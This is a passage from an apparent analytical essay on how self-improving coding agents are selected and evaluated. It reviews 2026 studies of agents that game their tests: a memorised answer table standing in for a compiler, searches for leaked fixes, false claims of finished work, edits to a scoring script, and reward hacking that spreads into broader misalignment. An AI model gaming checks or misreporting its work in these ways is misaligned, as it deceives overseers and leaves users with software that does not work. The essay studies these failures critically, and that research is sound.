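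The search fairly clearly helped, but it is less clear by how much. Teams of one, three, four and five sub-agents, ranked in the same way, solved between 13.7% and 16.7% of the same 300 issues. If the researchers settled on teams of two after seeing these results, the 20.0% is partly luck, because it is the highest of five scores. The average over all five team sizes is 16.6%, which would make the gain about four points instead of eight. On SWE-bench Verified the gain was 3.4 points, from 49.8% to 53.2%.

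### Deciding whether a patch is worth testing

BOAD learns from a set of issues and then delivers a fixed team. The controller in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) works within a single task. The agent has a candidate program and can run a check that uses little compute, rewrite the program, run the full tests or give up. The low-compute checks include a syntax check, a few public tests and a review by a small language model. A program counts as correct if it passes the full tests.

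The controller keeps one number, the probability $b$ that the current candidate is correct. Suppose $b$ is 25%, and the reviewing model approves 80% of correct programs and 40% of incorrect ones. An approval raises $b$ to 40%. If a rewrite repairs 15% of incorrect programs and breaks 5% of correct ones, rewriting the candidate then moves $b$ to $0.40\times0.95+0.60\times0.15=47\%$. Running the full tests has an expected value of

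$$bR - C$$

where $R$ is the reward for a correct program and $C$ is the cost of the tests. With $R=100$ and $C=90$, the tests are worth running only if $b$ exceeds 90%.

The controller's belief resets for each task. Papamarkou and colleagues estimated the approval and repair rates beforehand, from programs whose correctness they already knew, and these rates stay fixed while the agent works. The controller therefore adapts to evidence about the current program but does not use that evidence in later tasks.

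The experiments compared two Bayesian controllers, one that looks a single step ahead and one that plans up to three steps, with simpler rules on six language models and nine benchmarks. The best rule depended mostly on the cost of the full tests. When the tests cost less than about a tenth of the reward, running them on every candidate worked best. At moderate costs, a single public test usually did as well as the Bayesian controllers, provided that it predicted the results of the full tests well. The Bayesian controllers did best when the full tests cost about as much as the reward or more.

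The largest gains came on SWE-bench, where the researchers set the price of the full tests at 90 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues, both controllers beat the rule "always run the full tests" by 67.3 points per issue. A controller that gives up immediately would gain the same amount. Giving up scores 0 and always testing scores $100p-90$, where $p$ is the share of correct patches, so giving up wins by $90-100p$. This difference is 67.3 if 17 of the 75 issues held back for the comparison had correct patches. The gains for the other five models on this benchmark also correspond to whole numbers of correct patches out of 75. The controllers apparently avoided the charge for testing by declining the work, which the scoring rewards because it mistakenly has no penalty for an unsolved bug.

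The price of 90 also doesn't suit every repository. Half of the SWE-bench test runs the researchers timed finished within two seconds, but the suite for the Python library Requests took about 11 minutes. On the seven benchmarks where the price of testing was low, the controller that plans ahead mostly scored within five points of always testing. The one-step version sometimes lost more than 15 points, because it treats every rewrite as a fresh attempt and doesn't account for the benefit of several repairs in a row.

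The experiment also shows how much the quality of a quick gate, here the public tests, varies between benchmarks. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, correct programs passed the public tests at least 70 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. On MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises, the gap was only 7 points for programs written by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, so passing barely changed the belief that a program was correct.

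### Choosing which memory to use

A controller can also keep learning while the agent works. In *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an agent solves a stream of tasks and saves a record of each one. Before the next task, a controller chooses whether the agent should work without memory, read similar past cases, read general guidance distilled from past cases, or distil new guidance and use that.

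The controller describes the situation by a list $x$ of nine numbers, which cover how closely the stored memories match the task, how well they have worked before and how mixed their outcomes were. For each action it keeps two running totals. After a task with reward $r$ (1 for success and 0 for failure), it updates the action it used:

$$A \leftarrow \gamma A + xx^{\top}, \qquad b \leftarrow \gamma b + r\,x$$

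For the other actions, the controller only multiplies both totals, $A$ and $b$, by the forgetting factor $\gamma$. If $x$ were just 1, $A$ would be the discounted count of runs and $b$ the discounted count of successes, as in the version of Thompson sampling with fading counts. Because $x$ has nine numbers, the totals instead give a weight for each feature. For each action, the controller draws a set of weights from the posterior, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Zhao and colleagues also tested an upper-confidence-bound version, with similar results.

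The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that the agent solved on its first attempt.

| Language model | No memory | Always past cases | Always guidance | Hand-written rule | Learned by Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.8% | 64.2% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.2% | 52.2% | 53.0% | 51.4% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 48.2% | 58.4% | 58.6% | 57.0% | 58.8% |
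| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.2% | 48.6% | 48.6% | 48.0% | 48.8% |

Memory added 10 to 12 points for three of the models and nothing for Kimi-K2.5. Learning which memory to use added almost nothing more. The learned controller beat the best fixed policy by 0.4 points with GPT-5.2, which is two of the benchmark's 500 issues, and trailed it by three issues with DeepSeek-V3.2. Thompson sampling can only help when some options perform better than others, and here they were nearly equal.

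The choice mattered more on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, where the learned controller with GPT-5.2 reached 67.4%, compared with 63.7% for always using guidance and 56.0% for always using past cases. Memory can also lower scores. When the agent received both guidance and past cases on every SWE-bench task, from a store it had already built, it solved 48.8% of the tasks, four percentage points less than with no memory.

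To test whether continued learning helps, they froze the controller halfway through the stream while the memory kept growing. Success fell by 5.5 points on MultiChallenge but by only 0.6 points, or three issues, on SWE-bench Verified. The controller takes little compute because it updates a few small matrices and needs no extra language model call. The whole system used 5.7 to 62.5 times fewer tokens per task than ACE, a method that puts a full playbook of lessons into every prompt.

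This controller comes closest to the agent with strategies A and B, because it uses Thompson sampling across tasks and gives old evidence less weight over time. It also needs each task's result before the next task begins. Zhao and colleagues list delayed rewards as a limitation because they make the updates noisy.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

The Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), both from 2025, select among whole versions of an agent, favouring those with high scores as the next to modify. The score both measures how well a version fixes bugs and serves as a proxy for how good that version's own modifications will be.

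These can differ. A version with a clever trick for one kind of bug may score well but write poor modifications, while a version with better tools for reading code may score modestly at first and produce much stronger successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore judge a version by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. What they would like to know is the expected score of the best agent that the clade will contain when the search ends:

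$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here $C(a)$ is the final clade of agent $a$, $U$ is an agent's success rate on the tasks, and CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. CMP is unknown during the search, so it is estimated by the clade's pass rate so far, pooling every test of the agent and its descendants. In an invented example, each agent has two descendants, and each version has attempted 20 tasks.

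| | Own passes | Descendants' passes | Passes in the clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 12 of 20 | 11 of 40 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Agent Q | 9 of 20 | 27 of 40 | 36 of 60 (60%) |

Thompson sampling would choose P for the next modification about 80% of the time if it used the agents' own results, but would choose Q about 99% of the time if it used the clade results.

At each step, the search can have an agent write a modified version of itself or test an existing agent on one more task. The older systems always did both together, so a new version that had failed nine tasks in a row was still tested on the rest of its batch. The Huxley-Gödel Machine creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, is at least the number of agents. With $\alpha=0.6$, 1,000 tests would allow about 63 agents. It uses the remaining steps to test existing agents.

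It chooses which agent to test by Thompson sampling on each agent's own passes and failures. Strong agents therefore get more tests and carry more weight in the clade's pass rate. This helps bring the estimate closer to its target, because the target depends on the best agent in the clade and a plain average would give the worst agents equal weight.

The search also explores less over time, because it multiplies both parameters of every Beta distribution by a number $\tau$ that grows as the budget runs down. Multiplying Beta(4,6) by ten gives Beta(40,60), which has the same mean of 0.40 but a third of the spread, so weaker options win fewer draws. At the end, the search returns the agent whose posterior has the highest value at a fixed percentile. At the 5th percentile, an agent with 80 passes in 100 has a value of 0.73 and ranks above one with 9 passes in 10, which has a value of 0.64, because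 the shorter record could more easily be luck.

On SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the clade estimate correlated with long-term improvement at 0.78 and 0.63, respectively. The measures that guide the two older systems had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. The final agents differed less. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% and 50% for the older systems' best. These percentages would fit a set of 60 tasks, which would make the lead two to four tasks. SICA also ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget. The saving in computing is clearer, since the new search used 2.38 times fewer processor-hours.

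The quality of a modification is a delayed outcome here, since it shows only after the agent's descendants have attempted tasks. Credit is easy to assign because the family tree records which agent produced which, and every pass by a grandchild also counts for its parent and grandparent. An agent with no descendants has only its own results, so a new agent with promising modifications can still lose to an older one whose descendants have done well.

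Wang and colleagues also connect their method to the Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. They show that a search with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as the Gödel Machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, and that tests are repeatable and their results don't depend on when they are run. Both assumptions suit a benchmark but not production, where each version does good or harm while in use.

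### Selecting without running the benchmark

The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses its test runs more carefully, but it still needs them. ELITE, the agent by Ren and colleagues that reads and combines its own modifications, works without them. It aims each modification at a specific weakness in the current code. A language model then identifies which changes complement one another, overlap or conflict, and which are unfinished or needlessly complicated. The combined version must also pass a trial run of the tool calls and the main program flow.

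In their comparison on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, all three methods ended within three points of one another.

| Method | How it decides what to keep | Success after the search | Time for the search, relative to ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELITE | Reading and combining code | 85.6% | 1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Benchmark score | 86.7% | 8.8 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Scores of the clade | 88.3% | 3.2 |

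The starting agent solved 60.0%. Using test scores helped the other two systems solve about one or two more tasks out of 60 than ELITE, but they took three to nine times as long to run. If those systems searched on the same tasks used to measure the final result, their scores also include some luck from selection, which ELITE's cannot. The results are probably close because a strong language model already writes mostly useful changes to an agent's harness, so choosing among them adds little. An agent with weaker ideas, or one that has already made the obvious improvements, might depend more on test scores.

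ELITE's loop also doesn't directly encourage agents to game the benchmark, because a shortcut that raises scores gives the agent no advantage during the search. But the language model that judges the changes misses some kinds of problems, and a change that looks sensible can still be harmful.

### Whether the gains carry over

Selection is worthwhile if the improvement carries over to a new task or model. The Huxley-Gödel Machine developed an agent on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini. When run with the larger GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, the agent matched the best officially checked agents designed by people, which is encouraging. Both benchmarks come from the same collection of Python issues, so this result tests transfer to a new model more than to a new kind of work. ELITE's final agent solved 73.3% of its tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot without further changes. Measuring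 how much of that is improvement would require the starting agent's scores on the same benchmarks.

Other transfers were weaker. BOAD's two sub-agents raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Live from 13.7% to 16.3%, a gain of eight issues. The model they were developed with gained 23. Here the kind of task stayed the same and only the model changed.

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of task. It had coding agents try to improve other agents' harnesses in 105 runs over five benchmarks. An optimising agent could read the target agent's code and run records, change anything except the model, and run up to eight full evaluations. The system kept the version that scored best on validation tasks and used separate test tasks only at the start and end.

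On three tool-use benchmarks, the best set-ups raised scores by roughly 8–9% on average, but they gained almost nothing on two benchmarks of science and mathematics questions. A better harness can give a model a search tool or stop it from misusing one, but it apparently does little for reasoning inside the model. The best version on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, scored 4.3 times its baseline, so reporting only the winner would be misleading. Ursekar and colleagues also describe transfer to other models as fragile.

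The best version usually appeared before the halfway point of a run, so later evaluations usually led to no further improvement. Claude Code raised scores by 3% when it had only the data and a limited allowance for model calls, but by 8% when it had tools that showed it detailed records and saved each version. Better records of what went wrong can therefore improve scores more than extra rounds of selection.

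Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) report the sharpest drop between practice and test scores in *AgentSWE*, a benchmark in which coding agents build or modify other agents on request. In ten of its 25 tasks, the builder starts with only a written requirement. It can submit its work repeatedly and receives scores on two example cases. The researchers then freeze the finished agent and run it on six hidden cases, where a language model grades what it did on a scale from 0 to 100.

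When builders finished these tasks with a score of 90 or more on the examples, their agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Part of this drop comes from the benchmark's design, because the examples demonstrate only a small part of the requirement and the hidden cases deliberately cover parts that the examples leave out. A builder that satisfied the examples honestly and stopped there would also score badly. The drop therefore combines overfitting, in which the agent works only on the cases its builder saw, with failure to build what the examples left out. In both cases, the customer receives an agent that does about a tenth of what she asked for in writing.

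Wang and colleagues found other failures in the records. Some deliveries contained code that looked complete but did nothing when it ran, and builders claimed to have finished work that their own logs showed was unfinished. Scores changed but stayed low with more example cases, an instruction to test and a longer budget.

The five tasks closest to self-improvement give the builder a working agent and a numerical target. No builder closed more than 5% of the remaining distance to the target on average, and only 13 of 25 runs ended above the starting agent on hidden cases. If the starting agent scores 40 and the target is 100, closing 5% of the distance means reaching 43. These results look much worse than the rise from 60% to about 87% on SWE-bench Pro, although the tasks and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, a large gain on one benchmark does not mean that coding agents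 can improve any agent they are given.

### How small a rise in incidents would cancel a gain

The loops in these experiments learn from test results, a model's judgement of a run, or a model's reading of code, but not from production outcomes. Each loop that scores patches by tests would have counted the Sydney patch as a success, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would also have credited every ancestor of the agent that wrote it.

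A small rise in the incident rate could outweigh the gains these experiments report. With GPT-5.2, memory raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 52.8% to 64.8%. Suppose a team saw the same improvement in its pass rate at the gates, 4.5% of shipped changes caused an incident, and each incident cancelled out ten good changes. The value per task would rise from $0.528\times(1-0.045\times11)=0.27$ to 0.33. But if the memories also led the agent to write slightly riskier code, and the incident rate rose to 5.35%, the value would fall back to 0.27.

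So a rise of less than one percentage point in the incident rate would cancel a 12-point gain. The team would need about 10,000 shipped changes from each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues, and nobody deploys the patches. The incident rate could just as well fall, since useful memories may prevent mistakes, and the benchmark result is compatible with a rise or a fall.

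The Huxley-Gödel Machine could include incidents in its records, because its search already credits agents with results that arrive late. An incident traced to a change could count against the version that wrote the change and each of its ancestors. But if one of agent Q's descendants caused the double charge, adding a single failure would lower the clade's pass rate only from 60% to 59%. Scoring the incident as −10 would lower the clade's average to 0.43, but the Beta model can't use such a score. The search would have to estimate the incident rate separately for each clade, as the two-stage value does for strategies A and B.

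## Experiments that compare passing the gate with doing the task

Researchers have tested whether a higher pass rate reflects a real improvement by scoring the same work twice, first on the measure the agent works towards and then on a stricter one that it never sees.

### Testing features one at a time and together

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write 30 programs, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent got a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, 59 on average. It wrote code, ran these tests and revised its work over many steps. The researchers then ran a second set of tests, 93 on average, that the agent had never seen.

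Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests mostly combine several. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, and a hidden test does both in a single query. The specification already asks for such combinations, and the reference programs pass both sets. An agent that built what the specification describes should therefore do about equally well on both. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap:

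$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

The researchers collected about 2,000 runs from Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that works with models from many companies. Visible scores were close to the maximum for every model, but hidden scores were lower and varied much more. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps between the two scores, but none eliminated the gap. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points under each of three search methods.

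Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. The worst gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so a team can't reliably predict a particular program's gap from its length.

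Selection can produce such a gap, as it did in one run where the task was to write a C compiler. The agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it selected by visible rather than hidden score.

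Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find columns from a join. Zhao and colleagues count such failures as reward hacking too, although they say these arise naturally when an agent works through tests of single features.

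Part of the gap would appear without any gaming, because a test that uses several features fails if any one of them is faulty. If each feature works 98% of the time and the faults are independent, a test that combines five features passes about 90% of the time, which is a gap of eight points. A small gap is therefore poor evidence of gaming, though Claude Code's gap of 43 to 48 points is far larger.

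Tests can also leave out part of the task. Zhao and colleagues ran their hidden tests on a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under continuous human supervision. Its developers had used a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, and the compiler passed them all. Its scores on the visible and hidden tests of *SpecBench* differed by 14.5 points. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice, which the compiler accepted when it should have reported an error. The standard suite only checked that valid programs ran correctly, and nobody had cheated to pass it.

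Showing the agent more tests did not reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly moved on several other tasks. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement there amounts to about three tests. The researchers suggest that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks feedback, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it. More search steps did not reliably close the gap either, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

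### Asking the agent to check itself

*SpecBench* describes in its appendix an earlier study in which agents tried to improve programs that already worked. On KernelBench, they rewrote 43 kernels, small programs that do heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. The visible score was the kernel's speed when it ran alone, and the hidden score was the speed of a whole training run that used it. On ALE-Bench, the agents worked on ten scheduling, packing and similar problems. They saw their scores on some test cases, and the researchers graded them on the full set.

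Three models worked on each task for 100 steps. The visible score improved but the hidden score did not in 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs. Longer searches made the problem worse. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 after 100.

Some of these cases may be honest work that made no practical difference. If a kernel takes up 2% of the training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, and small timing errors can hide that. The study still counts the run as reward hacking if the measured training speed does not rise. For a team that wants faster training, the visible score is misleading in either case.

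Zhao and colleagues also tried a remedy called retrospection. At certain points, the model reviews its changes and scores for signs that it has been exploiting the benchmark. If it finds any, later prompts include a warning. The tests and scoring stay the same. The table shows the share of runs with a visible gain but no real gain.

| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
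| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each new best score lowered the rate by 19 points on KernelBench and raised it by 21 on ALE-Bench. Random reviews helped on KernelBench at 15% but not at 10% or 20%, and there is no obvious reason only the middle setting should work. The ALE-Bench rates are also uncertain because they come from only ten problems. Retrospection may have had little consistent effect because it only gives advice. The search still selects by visible score, so it keeps suspicious changes that score well.

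In a pilot experiment reported in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a sign-up page to win more sign-ups from simulated users. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent could not reach. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them.

Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an agent's change. The first was to trust the agent's claims, which meant keeping every change, and later changes undid 19% of the best result the agent had reached. In the second, a stronger model read the whole page, the changes and its own past verdicts, with instructions to reject anything that lacked evidence. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. The third was to keep a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.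 This worked almost as well when the agent learned only the verdict (110.0 sign-ups on average) as when it also saw the numbers (113.0), so the benefit came mainly from basing the decision on outcomes.

On a second task, where the page showed whether the agent had succeeded, the judging model stopped accepting changes that brought no improvement. By this reasoning, a reviewer could have found the Sydney fault, because the evidence was in the code, but could not have known whether customers would like the new renewal time. The study is a preliminary draft that tested one agent and used a formula in place of users. The formula gave its answer immediately, whereas production outcomes can take weeks.

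### A lineage that gamed its tests less

Weco AI, the company behind *SpecBench*, has also reported a case in which gaming declined under selection. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had one agent repeatedly rewrite the code of another, whose job is to improve programs for machine learning and related work. Each new version works on a fixed set of tasks and sees only the visible scores. It then hands in one program per task, and the system grades the version by hidden scores:

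$$g(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{hidden}}(\hat{x}_t)$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the program that agent $a$ submits for task $t$, and $T$ is the number of tasks. A rewrite replaces the current version only if its grade is higher. In eight days, the loop tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

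None of the tasks used for selection involved graphics kernels, so the researchers could use kernels to measure gaming. They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. A case counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster alone but crashed or lost over half of that gain in training. The rate was 55% for the first version of the agent, 39% for one from the middle of the run and 32% for the last, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent.

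Out of 38 cases, these rates are 21, 15 and 12 cases. A fall from 21 to 12 would be fairly unlikely by chance if the cases were independent, but cases that share a kernel or a training program are not. The last version's lead over the engineers' agent is only three cases. The rates also come from a single lineage, and another might give different results.

Why did longer selection increase gaming in one study and reduce it in the other? The designs differ in several ways.

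| | Kernel study by Zhao and colleagues | Lineage study by Srikanth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | One program for one task | The agent's own code |
| What the agent sees | Visible score | Visible score |
| What decides which version survives | The same visible score | Hidden scores on many tasks |
| Steps per kernel | 100 | 20 |
| Result | Gap grew with more steps | Rate fell from 55% to 32% |

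The hidden grade is the most plausible explanation. Suppose the loop grades agents on 20 tasks, and one rewrite finds a loophole that raises its visible score on one task from 0.5 to 1. This would raise a grade based on visible scores by 0.025, more than twice the average gain of about 0.011 from the seven accepted rewrites, but it would not change a hidden grade. The study has some direct evidence of this, since about a quarter of the rewrites that the loop graded and rejected across three runs had beaten the current version on visible scores.

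Selection across tasks probably helped too. A table of stored answers can score best in a search for one compiler, but an agent that relies on such tables does badly on most other tasks. In the last version, every prompt for new code also includes a reminder that hidden data determine the final score and an instruction to prefer robust solutions. That version also adds a penalty for unusually high scores, but the penalty does not explain the decline because it never changed which program the agent chose. The shorter budget does not explain the decline either, since every version had the same 20 steps, although it may have kept all the rates lower.

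Srikanth and colleagues do not identify which rewrites reduced the gaming. A direct test would start two loops from the same agent, select by visible scores in one and hidden scores in the other, and compare the results on kernels.

A hidden grade can also be wrong. The average accepted gain of 0.011 is not much larger than the differences of 0.004 to 0.007 that the researchers treat as noise, so some of the seven rewrites may have been accepted by chance. But the last version beat the first on four outside benchmarks and matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four.

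The last version also contains a patch to a scoring script that had marked every test case in a task as failed whenever one case failed. Srikanth and colleagues fairly describe the patch as a repair, but it can raise the agent's own grade, and the ability to edit the script also lets the agent corrupt its scoring.

A team can copy the main feature of this design by letting the agent use visible tests while it works, but basing its choice of strategy on pass counts from hidden tests. Suppose hidden tests reject ten of the 46 changes that passed the gates under strategy A (the minimal patch), and three of the 42 under strategy B (the failing test first). A's record drops from 46 passes in 50 to 36, and B's from 42 to 39. Thompson sampling would then choose B about three times in four instead of one time in eight.

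### Training on tests that accept wrong patches

Tests have a more lasting effect when they provide the reward for training a model. The data software company Snowflake built Arctic-SWE, a system that trains small models to fix bugs. Snowflake also audited three public sets of training tasks by giving an agent the correct fix and the tests for each task, then having it try to write a plausible but wrong patch that would pass. The agent succeeded on 5,351 (30%) of the 17,861 tasks that met the usual standards.

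One of these tasks is to rename EnumMeta to EnumType in a Python library, following a change in Python itself. The tests check only that the new name exists, so a one-line patch that makes EnumType an alias for EnumMeta passes all 20 tests without renaming anything.

The 30% depends partly on the agent that wrote the patches. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) made a similar attempt on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and compared each passing patch with the reference fix by running both. A patch that behaved differently from the reference passed on 22% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, and on 58% when the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. The rates were 8% and 22% when counting only differences on inputs that the issue mentions. A stronger agent would probably find more than 5,351 faulty tasks in Snowflake's sets too.

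Agents that are only trying to fix the bug produce fewer wrong patches. Rajan checked 873 patches that had passed their tests and become training data for a coding model. All of them differed in wording from the reference fix, and 19.4% gave a different result from it on a case the issue describes. A language model judged most of those differences harmless, such as differences in formatting, but judged 6.9% of the patches wrong. In a second training set, the figure was 5.4%. No person checked these judgements. A second model also reviewed the first set, and 10.5% of the patches were judged wrong by at least one of the two models.

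The 5–7% rate estimates how many passing patches are wrong when agents work normally. The 22–58% rate shows how many tasks an agent could pass without doing them correctly, if selection had pushed it towards passing by any means. A team that measures only the first rate may think its gates are safer to optimise than they are.

Snowflake also examined whether stronger tests produce better models. It had an agent strengthen the tests for 4,889 tasks, then trained one model on those tasks with the original tests and another with the stronger ones. The model trained with the stronger tests did better on held-out tasks at every checkpoint, and after 200 steps it had beaten the best result the other model reached in 350. In a separate comparison, a model trained on 7,500 filtered tasks scored 1.3 to 7.5 points higher across five checkpoints than one trained on 7,500 tasks that had failed the audit.

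By step 250, the model trained with the original tests passed every attempt on 40.9% of its training tasks, compared with 29.0% for the model trained with the stronger tests. Snowflake attributes the difference to patches that passed the weak tests without fixing the bug. Some of the difference could also come from new tests that reject good patches, but then the second model's better held-out results would be surprising. The main weakness is that each set of tests was used in only one training run. The same random variation affects every checkpoint in a run, so a win at every checkpoint is weaker evidence than wins in several independent runs.

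However, Rajan cites an experiment on MBPP's short Python exercises in which leaky tests changed held-out performance by only 0.20 points. The researchers had fixed their analysis in advance. Weak tests may do more damage on whole repositories than on short exercises, but showing that would require repeated runs on both kinds of task.

In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote to strengthen a test suite failed on the correct fix. After he discarded those, a model judging whether a new test would stop a wrong patch was wrong in 16 of 42 verdicts. The team can avoid both errors by running each new test on the wrong patch and the correct fix. After the double charge in Sydney, for example, a new test for the repeated hour should fail on the original patch and pass on the corrected one.

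### Whether gaming becomes a habit

A team can usually close a loophole it finds, but that may not be enough if the model has learned to look for loopholes.

Training tasks often contain traces of the published fix, and a model can search for these instead of working out the answer. In one run where Snowflake left the traces in place, the share of attempts in which the model searched for them rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 training steps. In a separate audit, another model took a shortcut of this kind in 19 of 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro, which raised its score by 15 points. Snowflake now removes the traces from training and evaluation.

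In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models new problems in an environment with no leaked answers to find. Nearly every model still looked for them, mostly on the hardest problems, though some looked much more often and persistently than others. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers.

The Snowflake run makes that explanation plausible, because training spread the same behaviour through one model. But we can't tell where a behaviour came from by looking only at how the finished model behaves. Looking for an existing fix isn't always cheating, either. An engineer who finds a bug in a library will sensibly check whether a newer version has fixed it. It becomes gaming when the task is to work out the fix and the agent uses a leaked answer instead.

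Other studies suggest that a little gaming can spread. Zhao and colleagues cite Khalifa and colleagues (2026), who found that early training data with 1% cheating examples led to severe reward hacking in later reinforcement learning. They also cite Thaman (2026), who saw the rate of exploits rise from 0.6% to 13.9% after reinforcement learning. Rajan cites research in which models that learned reward hacking in production coding environments became more broadly misaligned, acting against their developers' intentions in other situations too. The Weco lineage offers some hope that reductions in gaming can also spread, since it gamed less on a kind of task that was not used during selection. However, only the harness had changed in that case, not the model's parameters.

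An engineer can delete a shortcut from a self-improving agent's memory, but a habit in the model's parameters remains after the loophole is closed, and the agent will use it again wherever a new loophole appears. Pass counts don't show this habit, because a run in which the agent looks for the answer, fails to find it and then writes an honest fix counts as an ordinary pass. The team therefore also has to log attempts to find the answer.

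### Changes that pass and make later changes harder

An honest change that passes every test can still leave the code in a worse state for the next change. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SlopCodeBench*, using 36 programs that agents wrote from scratch and then extended in three to eight stages. For one program, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for more languages, and later for a more complicated kind of search. At each stage, the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code. It can't game the tests because it never sees them or their results.

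They measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. To calculate it, they give each function $f$ a mass

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

where SLOC is the number of lines of code and CC, the cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. A 100-line function with a CC of 20 has a mass of $20\times10=200$. If the rest of the program is ten 16-line functions with a CC of 3, each has a mass of 12, and erosion is 200/320, or 63%.

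Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages by adding nearly identical branches for each new option. None of the 15 models completed a program without failing a test. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. Across all models, the share of stages that passed the tests of core functions fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per stage more than doubled.

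| | Agents' programs | 473 open-source Python repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

Orlanski and colleagues also calculate that erosion grew about five times as fast in agents' code as in the repositories, but they compare a stage of an agent's program with a sampled commit. A stage adds a major feature to a small, new program, while a commit may change a few lines in a large one, so some of the difference in speed must come from the size of the step. The difference in verbosity is harder to dismiss, because only 18 of the 473 repositories were as verbose as the average agent program.

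A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid reduced erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36% for three OpenAI models, but in most cases both still rose from stage to stage. The prompt also lowered the share of stages that passed every test by 2.4 percentage points on average, and from 14.8% to 9.2% for GPT-5.5, so a team that judged the prompt by pass rate alone would remove it.

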